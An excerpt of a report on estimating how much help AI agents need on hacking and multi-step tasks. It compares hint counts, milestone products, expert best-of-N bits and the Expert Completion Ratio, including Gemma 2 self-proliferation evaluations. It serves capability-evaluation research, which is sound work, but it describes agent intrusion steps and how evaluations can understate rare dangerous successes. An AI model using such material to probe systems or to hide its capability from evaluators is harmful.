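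Penalties for hints also change behavior. ASSISTments gives no credit for a question once a student has answered it incorrectly or asked for a hint, so further hints don't lower the score. Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan found in *Optimizing Partial Credit Algorithms to Predict Student Performance* that after 56% of incorrect first attempts, the student went on to open the last hint, which contains the answer. Many of those students probably didn't need it. An agent that can request hints without penalty may do the same, and its hint count will then measure how readily it asks rather than how many hints it needs.

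Ostrow and colleagues used records of 866,862 solved problems to look for better penalties for hints and attempts. They scored every answer under all 441 combinations of 21 hint penalties and 21 attempt penalties, then checked how well each score predicted the student's next answer. The attempt penalty made a large difference, and low penalties worked best. The hint penalty made no reliable difference. They attributed this to students using hints rarely and unevenly, so the result may not hold where hints are common.

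Their data also show that a count can be uninformative over part of its range. With a penalty of 0.1 for each hint and each attempt, students with a full score of 1.0 got the next question right 80% of the time, and students with 0.7 did so 60% of the time. The rate stayed between 57% and 59% for scores from 0.6 down to 0.1, then fell to 47% for a score of zero.

### Counts and human interventions in hacking tests

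In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on Bandit, a free game that teaches beginners the Linux command line. Each of its 33 levels hides the password for the next. The researchers' program passed the model's commands to the game's server one at a time and returned the output. Eight levels needed a kind of connection the program couldn't provide, which left 25 to test.

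GPT-4o solved 18 of the 25 levels without help. It solved two more, levels 21 and 22, after Bakker and Hastings added one sentence to the instructions, and it never solved the other five. They count all 20 and report an 80% success rate, but the unaided success rate, as defined in this report, is 72%.

The added sentence was the same for both levels. The model had to examine a scheduled job, but the folder held several, with different numbers in their names. GPT-4o kept repeating the same commands until the researchers told it which number to look for. A human player would have guessed, because the number is that of the next level and players know which level they are on. The program never gave the model its level number, so the hint made up for that missing information. With the level number, GPT-4o might have needed no hint on either level.

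The five failures are even harder to express as counts. On levels 20 and 23, the model failed whatever the researchers told it, but they don't report how many hints they tried. Level 12 requires a player to stay in one folder while unpacking a file. The model's commands closely resembled the correct solution, but the program opened a new session for every command, which sent the model back to its home folder each time. More hints about the file would have helped little because the main problem was the connection.

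Bakker and Hastings showed that a small hint can matter, but they had no prewritten list of hints and no rule for when to give them, so their study doesn't measure how much help GPT-4o needed. They also tested an old model on beginner tasks whose solutions are easy to find online.

Competitions offer another kind of evidence. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2025 contest with 16 challenges, in which teams could direct a model themselves, leave everything to an autonomous agent or combine the two. The 17 teams that directed a model solved 2.7 challenges on average. The two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined the approaches averaged 7.7.

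The teams able to build an agent may have been more skilled to begin with, a possibility that Xi and colleagues raise. This is a likelier explanation for the figures than constant human involvement making an AI system worse, but two or three teams are too few for a firm comparison. The amount of human involvement is also a poor measure of help. In 48 recorded conversations, people who left the thinking to the model exchanged about 1.8 rounds of messages with it, while those who reasoned along with it exchanged about 10.3. Many of those messages would have contained only an error report or a request to continue, with no information about the solution.

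The opposite problem arose when a participant entered an agent as autonomous but sent it a message that named two weaknesses in the target and explained a detail of how to exploit one of them. The organisers disqualified the run because they couldn't tell which steps the agent would have found alone. The message counts as one intervention, yet it contained at least three hints. An evaluator who counts hints has to define a single hint before the runs begin. Otherwise, the total will depend on how someone happened to divide the sentences.

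### Tasks that the agent never solves

Hacking agents can fail even with very detailed help. No agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests solved all 40 tasks when given the full bug report. If an agent fails after all four hints on a list, the evaluator knows only that it needs more than four, which statisticians call a censored result. Tutoring systems avoid this problem because the last hint gives the answer, so every student eventually finishes and every question has a hint count.

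Leaving out the unsolved tasks gives misleading averages. On Bandit, GPT-4o needed no hints on 18 levels and one hint each on levels 21 and 22, an average of 0.1 over the levels it solved. If it had failed those two levels as well, the average would have dropped to zero, so a worse performance would have looked better. Counting the five unsolved levels as two hints each gives an average of 0.48, and counting them as ten each gives 2.08, with no basis in the data for choosing between them. The median is safer because here it is zero however many hints the unsolved levels would have taken, since GPT-4o solved more than half of the levels without hints.

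The calculation is harder when tasks have lists of different lengths, or when some runs end early. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients leave a study before it ends, and they use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Applied to hints, it gives the share of tasks still unsolved after k hints:

S(k) = (1 − d₀/n₀) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ),

where nⱼ is the number of unsolved tasks on which the agent got to try with j hints, and dⱼ is the number it then solved.

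In an example with ten tasks, the agent solves two with no hints and two of the remaining eight with one hint. Two of the six still unsolved have no second hint on their lists, so the agent tries only four with two hints, and it solves two of those. The estimated share of tasks still unsolved after two hints is 8/10 × 6/8 × 2/4 = 0.3, so the agent would solve an estimated 70% with two hints or fewer. Treating the two tasks with short lists as failures would give 60%, and dropping them would give 75%. The estimate assumes that tasks with short lists are as hard as the rest, so it will be wrong if the evaluator wrote fewer hints for some tasks because they seemed easy.

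### A model for unequal hints

A statistical model can give each hint its own weight instead of counting every hint as one. A simple version comes from the models that test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions:

logit P = ability − difficulty + sum of hint effects.

P is the chance of success, and its logit is ln(P/(1−P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of zero means a 50% chance, and the chance rises as the logit rises.

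Suppose an agent's ability minus the task's difficulty is −4, and two hints add 2 and 1.5 to the logit. With no hints, the logit is −4, a success rate of 1.8%. The first hint raises it to −2, or 12%, and the second to −0.5, or 38%. The first hint has the larger effect on the logit but adds only 10 percentage points, while the second adds 26. For an agent that starts at −1, the same two hints raise the success rate from 27% to 73% and then to 92%, gains of 46 and 19 points. The model can therefore explain why the same hint raises the success rate by different amounts for different agents, even though its effect on the logit is constant.

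Minimum sufficient help is then the total effect of the hints an agent needs to reach a target success rate. The agent at −4 needs hints worth a total of 4 to reach 50% and about 5.4 to reach 80%, but its two hints provide only 3.5. Two hints worth 2 each provide as much help as four hints worth 1 each.

To estimate the effects of hints, an evaluator needs several agents to attempt several tasks repeatedly, with different numbers of hints. Statistical software then finds the agent abilities, task difficulties and hint effects that make the observed results most probable. This helps with hard tasks because an agent that never succeeds unaided can still get an ability estimate, as long as it sometimes succeeds with hints. For example, if a hint is estimated from other agents' results to raise the log-odds of success by 2, and this agent succeeds 12% of the time with the hint, its estimated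 unaided success rate is 1.8%. The ability of an agent that fails in every condition can't be estimated this way, because any sufficiently low ability would fit its results.

That inference assumes that a hint helps every agent equally on the logit scale. This assumption is badly wrong for the two agents from the archive task. They have nearly the same unaided success rate, but the credential raises agent A's logit by 8.7, to a 66% success rate, and agent B's by only 1.6, to a 0.16% success rate. An evaluator who estimated the credential's effect from agents like A, and then saw B's results with it, would conclude that B succeeds unaided once in 3.6 million attempts, when the true rate is once in 3,125.

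The model fails here because it represents a hint as a general boost, while the credential removes one specific obstacle. Real agents show similar differences. In Zhang and colleagues' results, moving from the bug's title to the full report raised the success rate on the logit scale by about 0.2 for Codex with o4-mini and about 2.3 for the custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are rough, since they pool 40 different tasks and the full report came with a stricter test of success, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain if the same hint helps every agent equally. The gains from the known flaws in Liu and colleagues' ranges were also uneven. *Explanatory item response modeling of children's change on a dynamic test*, which used graduated prompts with children aged five to nine, likewise starts from the observation that children differ greatly in how much they gain from training.

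The model also assumes that hint effects add up. On the archive list, the third hint names the file that contains the credential and the fourth gives the credential itself. Once the agent has the fourth hint, the third barely helps, but the model still adds both effects in full. Other hints only work together, such as an address and a password. An evaluator can check for these interactions by testing hints separately and in combination, but that takes many more runs.

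Evaluators can drop the assumption that a hint helps every agent equally by estimating a separate effect for each agent and hint. With ten agents and four hints, that means estimating 40 effects instead of four. Evaluators most want to measure the agents that almost never succeed, but those agents' results contain the least information for estimating these effects.

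## How are an expert's choices converted into bits?

A hint count depends on how the evaluator wrote and divided the hints. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses an expert's choices instead of written hints. The agent proposes several next actions, and a human expert picks one. A pick counts for more bits when the agent's own model gave the action a lower probability, and the evaluator adds up the bits over the run.

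### Four estimates, in order

The expert comes in only when cheaper methods fail. Phuong and colleagues wanted to estimate the unaided success rate, and they had four ways to do it, each a fallback for the one before:

1. Run the whole task several times and take the share of successes.
2. If every run fails, divide the task into milestones and measure the success rate at each.
3. For a milestone the agent never passes, let an expert pick among its proposed actions.
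4. If that fails too, calculate the probability that the model assigns to a solution written by a human.

The milestone estimate multiplies the separate rates, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, as in the earlier formula for the archive task. To measure each rate, the evaluator starts the agent with the previous milestones already complete. Phuong and colleagues set up each starting point with a human-written solution. Højmark and colleagues started each attempt from one of the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone, which is possible only if the agent has completed that milestone at least once.

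Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gives a more precise estimate than running the whole task. If an agent has an even chance at each of the archive task's five steps, its true success rate is 3.1%. An estimate from 100 whole-task runs typically misses that rate by about 1.7 percentage points, while an estimate from 100 runs at each step typically misses it by 0.7 points. Those 500 shorter runs use roughly as much compute as 100 full-length runs, because each covers only a fifth of the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the idea to multilevel splitting, a technique for estimating rare events that dates from 1951.

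But if the agent never succeeds at one milestone, the product of the success rates is zero. Phuong and colleagues ran the agent ten times at each milestone and also reported an upper limit on its chance of completing the task, assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the runs. On a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 runs, and the limit was below 1 in 2,700. By the same calculation, 40 failures at the whole task would give a limit of about 1 in 12. The milestone limit is much lower because it assumes that the agent has to pass all four milestones in order. It is also the same for both models, so it doesn't show which came closer to succeeding.

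### Picking from the agent's own proposals

Expert best-of-N is meant to provide that missing information. Each time the agent has to act, the procedure is as follows:

1. The software asks the model for N possible next actions instead of one.
2. It removes duplicates.
3. It ranks the remaining actions by the probability the model gave to the full text of each.
4. The expert reads from the top and picks the first action that they expect to make progress.
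5. The software runs that action and shows the agent the output.

The expert only chooses from actions the agent proposed and writes none of their own. They take the first useful action on the ranked list, which keeps the help small. Searching the whole list for the best action would often lead them to a lower-ranked one and make the agent seem to need more help than it did.

Long actions tend to rank below short ones because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token a 90% probability, a 20-token command has a probability of 12% and a 60-token command 0.2%. A correct but long command can therefore rank below several short, useless ones, and picking it takes more bits.

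The expert also has to judge each action before seeing what it does, and two competent people may disagree. On the archive task, one expert might accept a command that only lists files, while another might reject it and choose the third proposal. The first expert's choice counts as 1 bit and the second's as 3.58 bits, as the next part shows.

Højmark and colleagues tried the procedure on ten tasks involving terminal commands, Python programs and logic puzzles, with 16 proposals per turn and three runs per task. A run failed if the agent submitted a wrong answer or ran out of messages. This can happen even with a perfect expert, because the list of proposals may contain nothing useful. A failed run implies a success probability of zero, or an infinite number of bits, so the researchers left failed runs out of the average. This can mislead, just as leaving unsolved tasks out of an average hint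 count can.

### From rank to bits

In information theory, identifying an item of probability p takes −log2 p bits. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so three answers are enough to identify one of eight equally likely items, which matches −log2(1/8) = 3. When the items are not equally likely, the best code gives shorter labels to the more common ones. For example, four items with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can have the labels 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits also equal −log2 p. For a probability such as 1/6, the formula gives 2.58 bits, which is the average number of bits per item when someone encodes a long series of choices together.

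To apply this to an expert's picks, the evaluator needs a probability for each rank. Phuong and colleagues assumed that the expert picks rank i with probability

p(i) = 1/(i(i+1)),

so the cost of the pick is

−log2 p(i) = log2(i(i+1)).

The probabilities have to add up to one, and a short calculation shows that they do. Each term is a difference of two fractions, 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), so the sum over the first n ranks is

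(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/n − 1/(n+1)) = 1 − 1/(n+1).

Everything between the first and last fractions cancels, and the sum approaches 1 as n grows. With 16 proposals, the sum is 16/17, and the remaining 1/17 is left for ranks beyond the end of the list.

Many other formulas also give probabilities that add up to one. Højmark and colleagues consider this one reasonable because its probabilities fall with rank but are more spread out than those from an alternative such as 1/2^i. The table compares the number of bits under the two formulas.

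| Rank picked | Assumed probability | Cost in bits | Cost under 1/2^i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4.32 | 4 |
| 8 | 1/72 | 6.17 | 8 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.09 | 16 |

The two differ little near the top of the list, but the alternative assigns about twice as many bits to the last of 16 proposals, so a single bad turn would account for much more of the total.

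Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also used ranks to measure information. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) recounts that in 1951 he had a person guess the next letter of an English text until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. From these numbers he could derive only upper and lower bounds on the information in English, because the guesses didn't show how probable the person thought each letter was.

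Expert best-of-N loses the same information, because a pick at rank 1 counts as one bit whether the model was almost certain of that action or barely preferred it to the next. Shannon at least used the observed frequency of each number of guesses, while Phuong and colleagues fixed the probability of each rank in advance. Højmark and colleagues found that the method greatly underestimates how often agents succeed alone, and they attribute this to the fixed formula.

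### Adding up a run

Suppose an agent has failed every step of the archive task in every run, so the expert has to guide it from beginning to end. To keep the example short, assume each step takes one action.

| Step | Rank picked | Assumed probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the service | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2. Recover the credential | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3. Log in | 3 | 1/12 | 3.58 |
| 4. Gain control of the machine | 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
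| 5. Read the record | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole task | | 1/576 | 9.17 |

The bits add up to 9.17 and the probabilities multiply to 1 in 576. These are the same result in two forms, since 2^−9.17 is 1/576. For a run with picks at ranks i₁ to iₖ,

P ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁+1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ+1)) = 2^−(total bits).

The total number of bits depends on both how far down the lists the expert had to read and how the help is distributed. Picks at ranks 1 and 5 add up to 5.91 bits, while two picks at rank 3 add up to 7.17 bits, although the expert reads six proposals in both cases.

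Evaluators also have to decide how to average several runs. Three runs that needed 6, 9 and 12 bits of help average 9 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 512. Averaging the three implied probabilities instead gives about 1 in 168, because the 6-bit run contributes most of the sum. Neither average is wrong, but a published figure needs to come with the averaging method used.

### The probability of a human-written solution

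If the expert can't get the agent through, the last resort is a solution that a human has written out in full, including the reasoning between commands. The evaluator feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gives to each token of the reasoning and commands, given everything before it:

P ≈ p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(last token | all earlier text).

The commands' output is part of the earlier text, but the model doesn't have to predict it. The number of bits is still −log2 P.

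This estimate requires no successful run and no expert picks. But it is the probability that the model would write one particular solution word for word, so it excludes solutions with even slightly different wording. It is therefore a lower bound on the success rate and may be many orders of magnitude below it. For example, a 200-token solution in which every token has a 90% probability has an overall probability of about 1 in 1.4 billion, or 30 bits.

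Bits from this calculation also aren't equivalent to bits from expert picks. One pick from a list of 16 adds at most 8.09 bits, however long the action is, while the total for a written solution grows with every token. If an evaluator adds the two, a milestone that needed a written solution can easily outweigh all the others.

### What the bits offer and what they cost

The method gives a finite number even when every run fails, as long as someone can write a solution, and its results are in a unit that can be added across steps and tasks. Google used the method for this purpose when it released its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports results on ten challenges that test whether an agent could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. None of the three models completed any challenge from start to finish.

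| Model | Challenges completed | Milestones passed | Expert bits for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

Milestones passed and bits needed rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. Gemma 2 passed six more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and needed 564 fewer bits, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed only three more milestones than Gemma 2 and needed 1,416 fewer bits.

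Most of the bits probably came from human-written solutions, since even at 8 bits per pick, a total of 13,026 bits would take about 1,600 picks. If so, the totals mainly reflect the probability each model assigned to one person's wording, and much less how far down a list an expert had to go.

Collecting expert picks also takes a lot of expert time. Højmark and colleagues limited unaided runs to 30 messages, so three runs of that length on each of ten tasks could require 900 decisions, each by someone who knows the task well enough to recognise progress. Liu and colleagues allowed agents 500 steps on their cyber ranges, so a single run could require 500 decisions. The expert also has to choose again for every new model, because each one makes new proposals, whereas an evaluator can reuse a written list of hints.

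A second AI model could choose actions in place of the expert. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model choose among four or eight proposed actions at every turn of 89 terminal tasks. They wanted to improve the agent, so the stronger model looked for the best action rather than the first useful one, and they didn't calculate bits. An evaluator could rank the proposals, have the stronger model choose the first useful one, and calculate bits from its rank.

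Any method that only picks from an agent's own proposals is limited because it can't help when none of them is useful. With eight proposals per turn, the success rate of the smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, rose from 47.5% to 55.2%, although the models doing the picking solve more than 80% of these tasks by themselves. Some of the remaining failures may have been due to bad picks, but in an expert best-of-N test, all of them would count as infinite bits. Picking also increased the number of tokens the models wrote by a factor of 3.6 to 8.7. It requires a model that knows more than the agent, so an evaluator testing the strongest model available would still need a human expert.

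## Do expert bits predict how often the agent succeeds alone?

Phuong and colleagues' formula converts a total number of expert bits into an estimated success rate of 2^−bits. If the conversion worked, an evaluator could estimate success rates too low to observe. Højmark and colleagues checked it on tasks that agents sometimes solve alone, where the true rate is easy to measure. The estimates had almost no relation to the true rates.

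### The test

The ten tasks are chains of two to eight steps in which later answers depend on earlier ones. In one, the agent must work out how long a champion marathon runner would need to cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon. In another, it must submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the older GPT-3.5 attempted four.

The researchers ran each task from start to finish 100 times and sampled each milestone 100 times. They scored the full runs by a lenient rule, which checks only the final answer, and a strict rule, which also requires every intermediate answer to be correct and in order. The last column of the table gives their alternative to expert bits, the Expert Completion Ratio, which this section explains later.

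| Task | Model | True rate, lenient | True rate, strict | Milestone estimate | Expert bits estimate | Completion ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script changes | GPT-3.5 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | GPT-4o | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Debugging | GPT-3.5 | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
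| Secret Santa | GPT-4o | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Doubling | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

An expert-guided run counted as a success if its final answer was right, so the lenient rate is the fair comparison for expert bits. The estimates from expert bits are too low on all ten tasks, by 55 percentage points on average. They also rank the tasks poorly. Their rank correlation with the lenient rates is about 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is 0.95 for the milestone estimates and 0.77 for the completion ratio.

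On the debugging task, expert bits predicted a 5% success rate and the completion ratio predicted 29.8%. The completion ratio is close to the agent's strict success rate of 30%, but the correct comparison is with the lenient rate, which was 40%. Measured against the lenient rates, the completion ratio is off by 20 percentage points on average and the milestone estimate by 14.

### Why the estimates are too low

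Højmark and colleagues explain the error through importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. Instead of waiting for the event, a researcher samples from a different process in which it is common, and gives each sample a weight that corrects for the change:

P(success) = average over guided runs of w × S, with w = p/q.

S is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent would produce the run alone with probability p, and the agent and expert together produce it with probability q. A run that the expert's guidance makes ten times as likely gets a weight of one tenth.

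Suppose the agent's next action is useful with probability s, and the expert picks at random among the useful proposals. Each useful action is then 1/s times as likely as it would be without the expert, so the step's weight should be s. Expert best-of-N instead assigns each rank a fixed weight of at most 1/2, so even a trivial step adds one bit.

Suppose a task has ten steps, 95% of the agent's actions at each step are useful, and a useless action ends the run. The agent succeeds 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time. The expert bits estimate is at most 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, even if the expert accepts the first proposal at every step. A similar gap appears in the doubling task, which has eight milestones. Eight picks at rank 1 give an estimate of 1/256, which rounds to the 0.4% in the table, but the agent solved the task 96% of the time.

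Phuong and colleagues used expert picks only at milestones the agent never passed, but easy steps can still matter there because a hard milestone can contain plenty of routine work, such as listing the files in a folder. Suppose a milestone takes 30 actions, and the agent is certain to get 29 of them right but has a 1% chance on the other. Its true success rate is 1%, but the method assigns at least 30 bits, which implies a success rate of less than one in a billion.

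At a very hard step, the estimate can instead be too high. Suppose only one action in 10,000 is useful. A list of 16 proposals will almost never contain one, so most runs will fail there. When a useful action does appear, the formula gives it a probability of at least 1/272, the value for rank 16. An evaluator who leaves failed runs out of the average, as Højmark and colleagues did, would then overestimate the chance of passing that step by a factor of at least 37. A total can therefore contain large errors in both directions, and an evaluator can't tell from the total which is larger.

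### Why no conversion formula can fix it

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can predict success rates from bits, whether it is 2^−bits or one fitted to tasks whose success rates are known. They consider an easy task with a low bit total and a hard task with a high one, then add trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of the easy task. Each step adds one bit and barely changes the success rate. Eventually the two tasks have the same bit total but very different success rates, so no function of the bit total can predict both.

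The totals might not match exactly, because picks below the first rank add fractions of a bit. To avoid this, suppose two agents attempt the archive task and the expert takes the top proposal at all five steps for both, so each total is 5 bits. Working alone, the first agent writes a useful action 99% of the time at every step and succeeds in 95% of its runs. The second, agent B, has a 20% chance at every step and succeeds in 0.03% of its runs. Agent B's most probable proposal can still be the right one if its other proposals are all different and each less likely.

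This example also shows that subtracting one bit per step, so that trivial steps count as zero bits, wouldn't fix the problem, because the rank of a useful action doesn't determine how often the agent would choose it. The subtraction would help with the doubling task, where eight bits minus eight steps leaves zero bits, which predicts 100% success and is close to the true 96%. But both agents on the archive task would also end up with zero bits.

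Expert bits might still track success within a set of tasks if the number of steps and the agent's confidence hardly vary across them. An evaluator would have to show this on tasks with measurable success rates before relying on it for tasks where success rates can't be measured.

### Counting how many proposals make progress

The importance-sampling analysis suggests counting each step as −log2 s bits, where s is the share of the agent's proposals that make progress. A step with a 95% share counts as 0.07 bits instead of 1. Ten such steps total 0.74 bits, which converts back to the correct 60% chance of succeeding at all ten. A step that always succeeds counts as 0 bits, so adding trivial steps no longer inflates the total, and the argument above does not apply to this version.

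The Expert Completion Ratio works this way, although its inventors report probabilities rather than bits. At each turn the software samples several proposals and keeps the duplicates, since a repeated action is evidence that the agent favors it. The expert counts how many would make progress and then picks the best one to continue the run. Multiplying the shares gives the estimated success rate:

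P ≈ s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ.

If 5 of 10 proposals make progress at the first step and 1 of 10 at the second, the estimate for the two steps is 5%. The researchers adjust the shares slightly so that 10 useful proposals out of 10 don't count as certain success.

The product of the step probabilities equals the agent's solo success rate only if any action that makes no progress causes the run to fail. Take two tasks with one step each, where half of the agent's proposals are right. In the first task, a wrong action ends the run, so the agent succeeds 50% of the time. In the second, the agent sees an error message after a wrong action and gets up to three tries, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time if the tries are independent. Both tasks have a count of one bit. The new way of counting bits therefore doesn't convert to the same success rate in every task either, but the remaining problem is easier to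 see and check, because an evaluator can let some of the rejected actions run and measure how often the agent recovers.

The agent's recovery from its own mistakes may explain the worst result in the table. On the freon task, which asks for the quantity of a gas under various conditions, the completion ratio was 23.9%, but the agent got the final answer right in 91% of its runs. The expert may also have misjudged some proposals. Newer agents are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes, so the bias from recovery could be larger for them.

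The method also assumes that all useful actions at a step are equally good starting points for the next one, which probably pushes the estimate up. The expert continues from the best of these actions, so later steps will tend to look easier than they would be for the agent alone. The inventors expected this and hoped it would offset some of the underestimation, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel on any particular task.

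The method also gives poor estimates for the steps that matter most when an agent always fails. With ten proposals, the smallest nonzero estimate is 10%. If the true chance of a useful proposal is 1%, none of the ten will be useful 90% of the time, and otherwise the estimate will be at least ten times too high. Measuring such a step accurately takes hundreds of proposals, and the expert has to judge all of them, whereas in expert best-of-N the expert can stop at the first useful one.

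### Solutions that milestones leave out

The milestone method needs no expert during the run, and it did best in the table. Under the strict rule, the true rate fell inside its 97.5% interval on nine of ten tasks. Under the lenient rule, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimate was too low each time. Two of the seven were near misses. On the marathon task, for example, the upper limit was 23.2% and the measured rate was 25%, a gap that chance could explain with 100 runs. The miss on the freon task was much larger, with an upper limit of 64.9% and a measured rate of 91%.

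The difference between the two rules comes from runs that reached the right answer by a route the milestones didn't cover. One task required a speed in kilometers per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Another had an intermediate question with 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed it could still guess and continue. Sometimes a model worked out an intermediate result but never submitted it.

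On the archive task, suppose the internal service has a second weakness that lets an agent in without the credential. Agent A recovers the credential once in 2,000 attempts but exploits the weakness in 20% of the runs that reach the service. It succeeds about 15% of the time, but the product of its five milestone rates is still 0.03%. An upper limit calculated from the milestones also assumes that every successful run passes all five, so it is no more reliable. More samples would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

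Multiplying step success rates works better when a task can be completed in only one way, which is true of few intrusions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used success rates on a random sample of steps to plan a run of a million steps. Each step had a known correct answer, and the error rate stayed stable as the puzzle grew. Creating a Bitcoin wallet, one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, also suits this method because the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address in that order.

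### Where the next milestone starts

The measured success rate at a later milestone depends on the quality of the agent's starting point. On the task with script changes, only 7 of GPT-3.5's 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor work. Starting the second milestone from those seven gave an overall estimate of 0.1%. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%. The strict success rate was 1%, so the first estimate was ten times too low and the second about four times too high.

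These ratios are rough because the 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. A true success rate of 4.3% would produce at most one success in 100 runs about 7% of the time, and a true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one about 10% of the time. The 43-fold gap between the two estimates is more informative, since most of it comes from the choice of starting point.

A hacking agent that breaks into a machine clumsily may leave behind crashed services or disorganized notes. A human-written start avoids these problems but may introduce others, such as a style of working that is hard for the model to continue. In their early experiments, Højmark and colleagues saw human-written starts bias the results in both directions.

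Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues include this uncertainty in their analysis of Phuong and colleagues' four-milestone task, which both models always failed. They calculate how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A real intruder often keeps some progress, since a stolen password usually still works after a failed login elsewhere.

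Both numbers are reliable only if no other route exists and the agent does no better from the positions it reaches alone than from the prepared ones. The limits on the step rates must also hold whatever has happened earlier in the run. Suppose two steps each succeed 10% of the time, and both depend on whether the model chooses a suitable overall approach at the start. Multiplying gives 1%, but the agent finishes 10% of the time, because a run that passes the first step always passes the second. Tests that measure each step from a fresh start would miss this connection.

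Milestones are still useful for finding out where an agent gets stuck. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents on long tasks, used checkpoints to show that Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed before it had obtained anything to reuse later in the task. This had made it seem bad at reusing what it obtained.

### How far the results reach

Højmark and colleagues' experiment is small, none of its tasks resembles an intrusion, and both models are several generations old. All but one of the lenient success rates were 25% or higher, while expert bits are meant for agents whose successes are too rare to observe. The table is therefore weak evidence of how large the error would be on a cyber range.

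The case against converting bits to success rates doesn't depend on those numbers, because the one-bit minimum and the examples with equal totals follow from the formula. The experiment probably understates the problem with milestones, because the researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which favor the method. A network with many machines and weaknesses offers more ways to bypass a milestone.

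The experiment also compared tasks, with only one model tested on each, so the results don't show whether bits would rank two agents correctly on the same task.

### Newer ways to estimate rare successes

Since 2024, researchers have developed several better-founded methods for estimating rare outcomes in language models, but have tested them mainly on single answers and short texts.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict the results of many attempts from a few. They assume that success rates across a set of problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters. They fit the curve to the number of successes on each problem, then use it to calculate pass@k for values of k much larger than the number of attempts they made. They also give more attempts to the hardest problems,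 because these largely determine pass@k when k is large. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

For a single hacking task that the agent never solves, such a prediction would depend almost entirely on the other tasks in the set. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows how much the assumed curve matters. Success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would both usually produce no successes in 16 attempts, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63% at the first rate and 1% at the second. On four sets of mathematics and programming results, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. More attempts per problem would reduce this uncertainty, but adding problems would not remove it.

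Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling with the correct weights in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train a modified copy of a model to produce the rare event often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This ratio is the p/q that expert best-of-N replaces with a fixed formula. The method worked for events as rare as one in a billion. For some events rarer than one in ten million, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included.

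The events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens, and the larger of the two models had 2.6 billion parameters. Longer outputs are difficult because the weight is a product with one factor per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at every token in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 117 over 50 tokens and about 10^414 over 10,000. A few samples with very large weights can then determine the whole estimate. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a related effect in agents. A model assigned about the same probability to the individual actions of its further-trained version as to its own, but was extremely unlikely to produce that version's complete successful runs.

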